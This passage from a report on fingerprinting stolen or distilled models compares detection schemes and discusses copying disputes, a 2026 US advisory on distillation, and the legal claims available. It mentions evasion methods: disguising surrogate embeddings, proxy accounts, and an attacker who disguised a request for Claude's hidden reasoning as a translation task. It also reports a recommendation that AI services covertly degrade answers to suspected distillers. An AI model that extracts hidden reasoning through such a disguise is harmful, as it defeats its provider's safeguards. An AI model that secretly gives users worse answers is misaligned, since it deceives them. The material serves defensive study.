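The experiments tested five GNN architectures on data about molecules, citations, purchases, social networks and financial records. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti compared COPYCOP with PreGIP, a watermark by Dai, Lin and Wang that the owner adds when first training a GNN to produce embeddings. PreGIP uses pairs of special graphs, and the distance between the two embeddings in each pair reveals the mark. The table gives AUCs for extraction without any disguise.

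| | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | ARMA | MixHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPYCOP, average | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| COPYCOP, weakest collection | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| PreGIP, average, scored by distance | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PreGIP, average, scored by angle | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

COPYCOP separated the models perfectly in 51 of the 70 combinations of dataset and architecture. It did worst with GraphSAGE on DBLP and the molecule dataset HIV, and with GIN and ARMA on Amazon. The samples may have been small, because every imperfect AUC is a multiple of 1/14 for GraphSAGE and of 1/18 for ARMA, as 14 or 18 pairs of models would produce. A perfect score on so few pairs would be weak evidence of a low false positive rate.

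PreGIP's lower scores fit the usual weakness of watermarks under extraction. But its ownership test doesn't compare embeddings directly, so Nandakumar and Chakrabarti had to choose a scoring formula for it. The difference between the last two rows shows how much that choice matters. PreGIP also did better than COPYCOP on some collections. On the financial records, for example, it scored perfectly for all five architectures, while COPYCOP did so for only two.

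Neither fine-tuning a surrogate nor pruning up to 40% of its weights had much effect on COPYCOP. Longer embeddings may be harder to handle, because every entry has to stop changing at once at a stationary point, and the search for such a point took longer as the embeddings grew. In 11 of the 14 collections, the embeddings had only eight entries, compared with 256 in the GROVE experiments.

### COPYCOP and GROVE on disguised embeddings

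Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested both GROVE and COPYCOP with 20 transformations, including the rotations and rescalings that caused problems for GROVE. As before, they counted how often a transformation changed which of two models looked more like a copy. Averaged over the five architectures, this happened in about 6% of comparisons for COPYCOP and about 21% for GROVE.

This comparison is harsh on GROVE. Three of the 20 transformations make the embeddings five times as long, so GROVE can't run at all, and the average counts each of them as 100% failure. That alone adds 15 percentage points to its average. Leaving those three out gives a different result:

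| Average share of answers that changed | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | ARMA | MixHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPYCOP, all 20 | 4% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 6% |
| GROVE, all 20 | 15% | 22% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| COPYCOP, 17 that keep the length | 5% | 2% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| GROVE, 17 that keep the length | 1% | 8% | 12% | 13% | 2% |
| PreGIP, 17 that keep the length | 7% | 33% | 14% | 16% | 13% |

On these 17, COPYCOP and GROVE both average about 7%. GROVE's inability to compare embeddings of different lengths is still a real weakness, since a thief can easily choose another length. But the overall average makes this one weakness look like a general fragility against disguises.

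The two methods fail on different disguises. Rotation and rescaling never changed COPYCOP's answers, but changed up to 48% of GROVE's. Adding a random number to each entry changed up to 26% of COPYCOP's answers and none of GROVE's. GROVE's result is surprising, because the added numbers alter every difference that its detector receives, and the paper doesn't explain it. Exponentiation was the worst disguise for COPYCOP, changing its answer in 40% of comparisons with ARMA. A verifier with access to embeddings could run both tests, but a thief could also combine two disguises.

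These figures measure stability, not accuracy, so a method that ranks a pair of models wrongly both before and after the disguise counts as fully robust. PreGIP's answers, for example, never changed after rotation, although its average AUC with GIN was only 0.65.

The experiments also didn't use everything GROVE's protocol allows. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti made their disguised copies by transforming the output of finished surrogates, and the inspection that Waheed and colleagues propose might expose this. They didn't test copies trained on transformed embeddings from the start. Those copies would pass the inspection but might be less exact, which would affect both methods.

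COPYCOP still needs embeddings, so a service that returns only probabilities or labels can avoid it. The idea might extend to probabilities when a network computes them from a node's embedding alone, because any input change that leaves the embedding the same also leaves the probabilities the same. However, a very confident model's probabilities barely change at any point, so the comparison with random points would be less informative. Labels would reveal almost nothing, because small input changes rarely alter them.

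### Choosing a scheme

An owner's choice depends first on what the suspect service returns, and then on whether the owner can still retrain the target.

| Scheme | What the verifier needs from the suspect | Is the target changed? | Thief in the tests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROVE | Embeddings, and the model for inspection | No | Trains on embeddings | Caught every unpruned copy in its designers' tests, but 74% of copies in another team's |
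| *GNNFingers* | Answers to constructed graphs | No | Modifies the surrogate after the theft | Sorted all 200 suspects correctly |
| Zhou and colleagues | Class probabilities | Yes | Trains on probabilities | High or perfect accuracy in 16 settings |
| Canary | Class probabilities | No | Uses one of ten stealing attacks | Higher negative-class F1 than GROVE on six datasets |
| *CITED* | Labels or embeddings | No | Trains on class scores or embeddings | AUC of 0.76–1.00 with labels and 1.00 with embeddings |
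| COPYCOP | Embeddings | No | Trains on embeddings and may disguise them | Average AUC of 0.89–1.00 without disguise |
| PreGIP | Embeddings, as scored in the COPYCOP tests | Yes | Trains on embeddings | Average AUC of 0.65–0.85 |
| Backdoor watermark | Labels | Yes | Trains on probabilities | Copies kept the mark only if the thief used the marked graph |

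## Does the risk of being identified deter model theft?

A fingerprint can deter a thief only if the thief expects a match to be costly. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. The copy comes to the owner's notice.
2. The test identifies it as a copy.
3. A court, a regulator or the public accepts the result.
4. The penalty outweighs the thief's gain.

Better fingerprints mainly strengthen the second premise. Suppose that owners notice 30% of copies, that the test identifies 90% of those, and that a court or the public accepts half of the matches. The chance that a thief faces any penalty is then 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135. Theft stops paying on average when

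penalty > gain / chance of a penalty

where the gain is what remains after the costs of stealing the model and disguising it. The table applies this to a thief who gains $100,000. All the probabilities are invented except the 59%, which is the share of copies extracted from labels that SAC caught in Godinot and colleagues' tests.

| Situation | Noticed | Identified | Accepted | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to deter |
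|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.135 | $741,000 |
| Perfect test | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | $667,000 |
| Owners notice twice as many copies | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.27 | $370,000 |
| Thief extracts the model from labels | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.089 | $1,130,000 |

A perfect test would raise the chance of a penalty only from 13.5% to 15%. A better test matters more against extraction, where current tests miss many copies, but even there the chance can't exceed 15% unless owners notice more copies or courts accept more matches. The factors also affect each other. An owner who lowers the threshold to catch more copies will accuse more innocent developers, and courts may then trust matches less.

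A thief who only has to give up the gain if caught still profits on average, because most thieves in this example keep the gain. The calculation also assumes that the thief knows the true probabilities. In practice, deterrence depends on what the thief believes, so a fingerprint doesn't deter theft if nobody has heard of it. An owner might therefore announce that a fingerprint exists while keeping its queries secret.

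None of the fingerprinting papers discussed so far measured whether thieves changed their behaviour. Their detection rates bear only on the second premise. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to compare attempted thefts before and after owners announced that their models were fingerprinted, ideally alongside similar services that announced nothing.

### Three public accusations

A 2024 dispute shows how a copied model can be identified. In May of that year, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. The developers of MiniCPM-V, a Chinese model linked to Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, recognised it as a copy of theirs. The code and configuration were almost the same apart from renamed variables. The most distinctive evidence was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, strips of Chinese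 writing more than 2,000 years old, and made many of the same errors as MiniCPM-V. The MiniCPM-V team had scanned and labelled the slips itself and had not published the data.

Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese bamboo slips, as MiniCPM-V could, and this shared ability worked much like a fingerprint, although nobody had prepared one. It was better evidence of copying than a shared ability to name a leaf disease, because an independent developer had no obvious way to train a model to read the slips. Two of Llama3-V's three developers apologised, and the team withdrew the model within days. MiniCPM-V was free to download, so the complaint was about uncredited copying rather than the theft of a secret.

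The second dispute began in July 2025, when an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights spread in each of the models' attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another, and found that the pattern across layers had a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied having built Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Pangu's developers also objected that the same measure gave high scores for other pairs of models.

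The two sides never agreed on a neutral test, and the accusation was never settled. Even a conclusive match would not have proved theft, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allows modification. A match would, however, have contradicted Huawei's account of how it built Pangu.

The third accusation, made in January 2026, collapsed. The head of the South Korean company Sionic AI alleged that another South Korean company, Upstage, had derived its language model Solar Open from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). Upstage was competing in a government programme that required developers to train their models from scratch. The main evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the weights of the two models' normalisation layers, which rescale numbers as they pass through the network.

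Such weights are often positive and close to one another, which makes cosine similarity misleading. Take two invented lists, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0). Their cosine similarity is

2.99 / 3.02 = 0.99

although the lists don't rise and fall together at all. Their correlation, which first subtracts the average of each list, is −0.5. Other analysts found that unrelated models also scored high on the measure used against Solar Open. Upstage held a public session at which it presented training logs and intermediate versions of the model, and the accuser apologised.

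Neither accuser offered a convincing set of scores for independent models, so the high similarity scores were weak evidence. Upstage's records were stronger evidence than any similarity score because they showed how the model had developed. A developer who keeps such records has a defence that doesn't depend on where anyone sets the similarity threshold.

All three suspect models were available for download, so outsiders could easily find them and inspect their weights. The plant-disease firm would find it harder to investigate a rival's classifier that was offered only through a paid service. The three cases also can't show how often thieves get caught, because unnoticed thefts don't lead to disputes.

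### The US advisory of September 2026

The largest accusations of extraction rely on a different kind of evidence. In the advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American language models on a large scale. The agencies list the models that each company allegedly queried and the abilities it sought. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies also describe how the companies allegedly gained access, including through resellers' proxies known as "transfer stations" and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers.

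The agencies' summary and their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot describe no fingerprint test of the finished Chinese models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the signs of distillation that the advisory gives, and they concern accounts and traffic:

- groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details
- frequent switching between models
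- thousands to millions of queries on a single topic
- the redirection of MiniMax's traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release

These signs could help a provider recognise a campaign. But the agencies mostly attribute queries to companies without publishing the records an outsider would need to check this. SecureWorld also points out that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness and present no direct evidence of it.

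The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only in late September 2025. The dates may be approximate, or the agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would not normally be illicit. Neither problem refutes the main accusation, but readers can't resolve them without the underlying records.

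The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

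When US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, people outside Beijing also doubted the evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers in several countries pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations.

A provider's traffic records may show that someone collected millions of answers, but not which model, if any, was trained on them. A fingerprint match may show that a particular model resembles the provider's, though the resemblance could have another cause, such as training on web pages where other people had posted the provider's answers. An accuser with both kinds of evidence would have a much stronger case, especially if the match concerned behaviour that appeared in the collected answers and nowhere else.

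### Extraction after the accusations

Anthropic's accusations give a rough indication of how companies behave after being named. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). In September it accused DeepSeek and Moonshot again and published new figures, including some for a much larger campaign that it attributed to Alibaba.

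| Anthropic's accusation | Companies | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | All five campaigns it described | Nearly 200 million |

The Alibaba figures come from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and the total comes from Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's claims.

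If Anthropic is right, public identification did not stop at least two of the three companies it named in February, and may have encouraged them to hide better. According to Internazionale, Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly trained on Claude's replies to live customer conversations, which look more like ordinary use than bulk queries do. In another case, according to Сизов, an attacker disguised a request for Claude's hidden reasoning as a translation task.

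The figures can't measure the effect of being named. They count only the exchanges that Anthropic detected and attributed, so better detection could explain part of the increase. The February and September counts may cover periods of different length, and nobody knows how much extraction there would have been without the accusations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute.

The companies also didn't face a heavy penalty for being named. The White House had promised in the spring to share information about distillation and help companies coordinate, but the commentators at Lawfare were "underwhelmed" by the specific actions. Bloomberg reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions in July and that lawmakers were considering penalties. The episode is therefore consistent with the fourth premise being false, but it doesn't show that identification would fail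 to deter companies that expected sanctions or the loss of a major market.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that companies using large-scale distillation greatly shorten development and spend less on training. These gains raise the penalty needed to deter them. A Chinese company with few assets in the United States may also doubt that an American court could collect the penalty.

The advisory's three main recommendations to American companies are to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Fingerprinting models is not among them. Altered answers make theft less rewarding even if nobody can later identify the copy. According to SecureWorld, the alterations could include shallower reasoning, and the company would not tell the account holder. A provider that wrongly suspected an honest customer would therefore give that customer worse answers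 without their knowledge.

### What a match could support in court

An accuser needs a legal claim as well as a fingerprint match. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied their government instead of suing because neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation. None of the disputes above seems to have produced a ruling in which a judge assessed fingerprint evidence. Existing law still offers three possible claims, described here mainly under US law.

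Many providers' contracts forbid customers to train competing models on the provider's answers. Anthropic says the campaigns it reported in February broke its terms of service. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it takes place within one company or under a permissive licence. A fingerprint match could help to show that a customer used the answers in a forbidden way, but not who opened the account or accepted the terms. Proxies make that harder to prove, and a developer who bought a finished dataset may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

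To win a trade secret claim, the owner has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret and that the defendant obtained or used it by improper means. Stolen weights fit this claim well, because a thief normally gets them through a break-in or a dishonest employee. Extraction is less clear, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering as improper, and a defendant could argue that it only studied the answers of a public service. If the defendant used false accounts, the owner could reply that the act counts misrepresentation as improper. A fingerprint match would support the claim that information passed from one model to the other, but much of the case would depend on how the defendant got access.

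A copyright claim requires a protected work and copying of that work. Code written by people qualifies, so the renamed code in Llama3-V would have been easier to litigate than its answers. Whether weights qualify is unsettled, because an automatic training process sets them and American copyright requires a human author. A language model's answers raise the same problem. An extracted copy also contains none of the original weights, so a match in behaviour would not by itself show that the defendant copied anything protected.

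For any of these claims, the accuser would probably need an expert to explain the test. American federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit such testimony. Fingerprint papers report error rates, but the defendant could reasonably ask whether the accuser chose the test inputs, and how many of the models the expert tested had the same architecture, pretrained weights and kind of training data as the defendant's model.

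A match is therefore most useful for justifying a closer investigation. If traffic records give a 20% probability that a rival extracted the owner's model, a match on the test in the example of 1,000 rival services raises it to 83%, provided that the test's errors are unrelated to the traffic records. There is still a 17% chance that the rival is innocent, but the match could help persuade a court to order the rival to disclose its weights, training data and logs. The owner could use this evidence to establish facts that a match rate can't, such as where the training labels came from and when the rival first had a working model.
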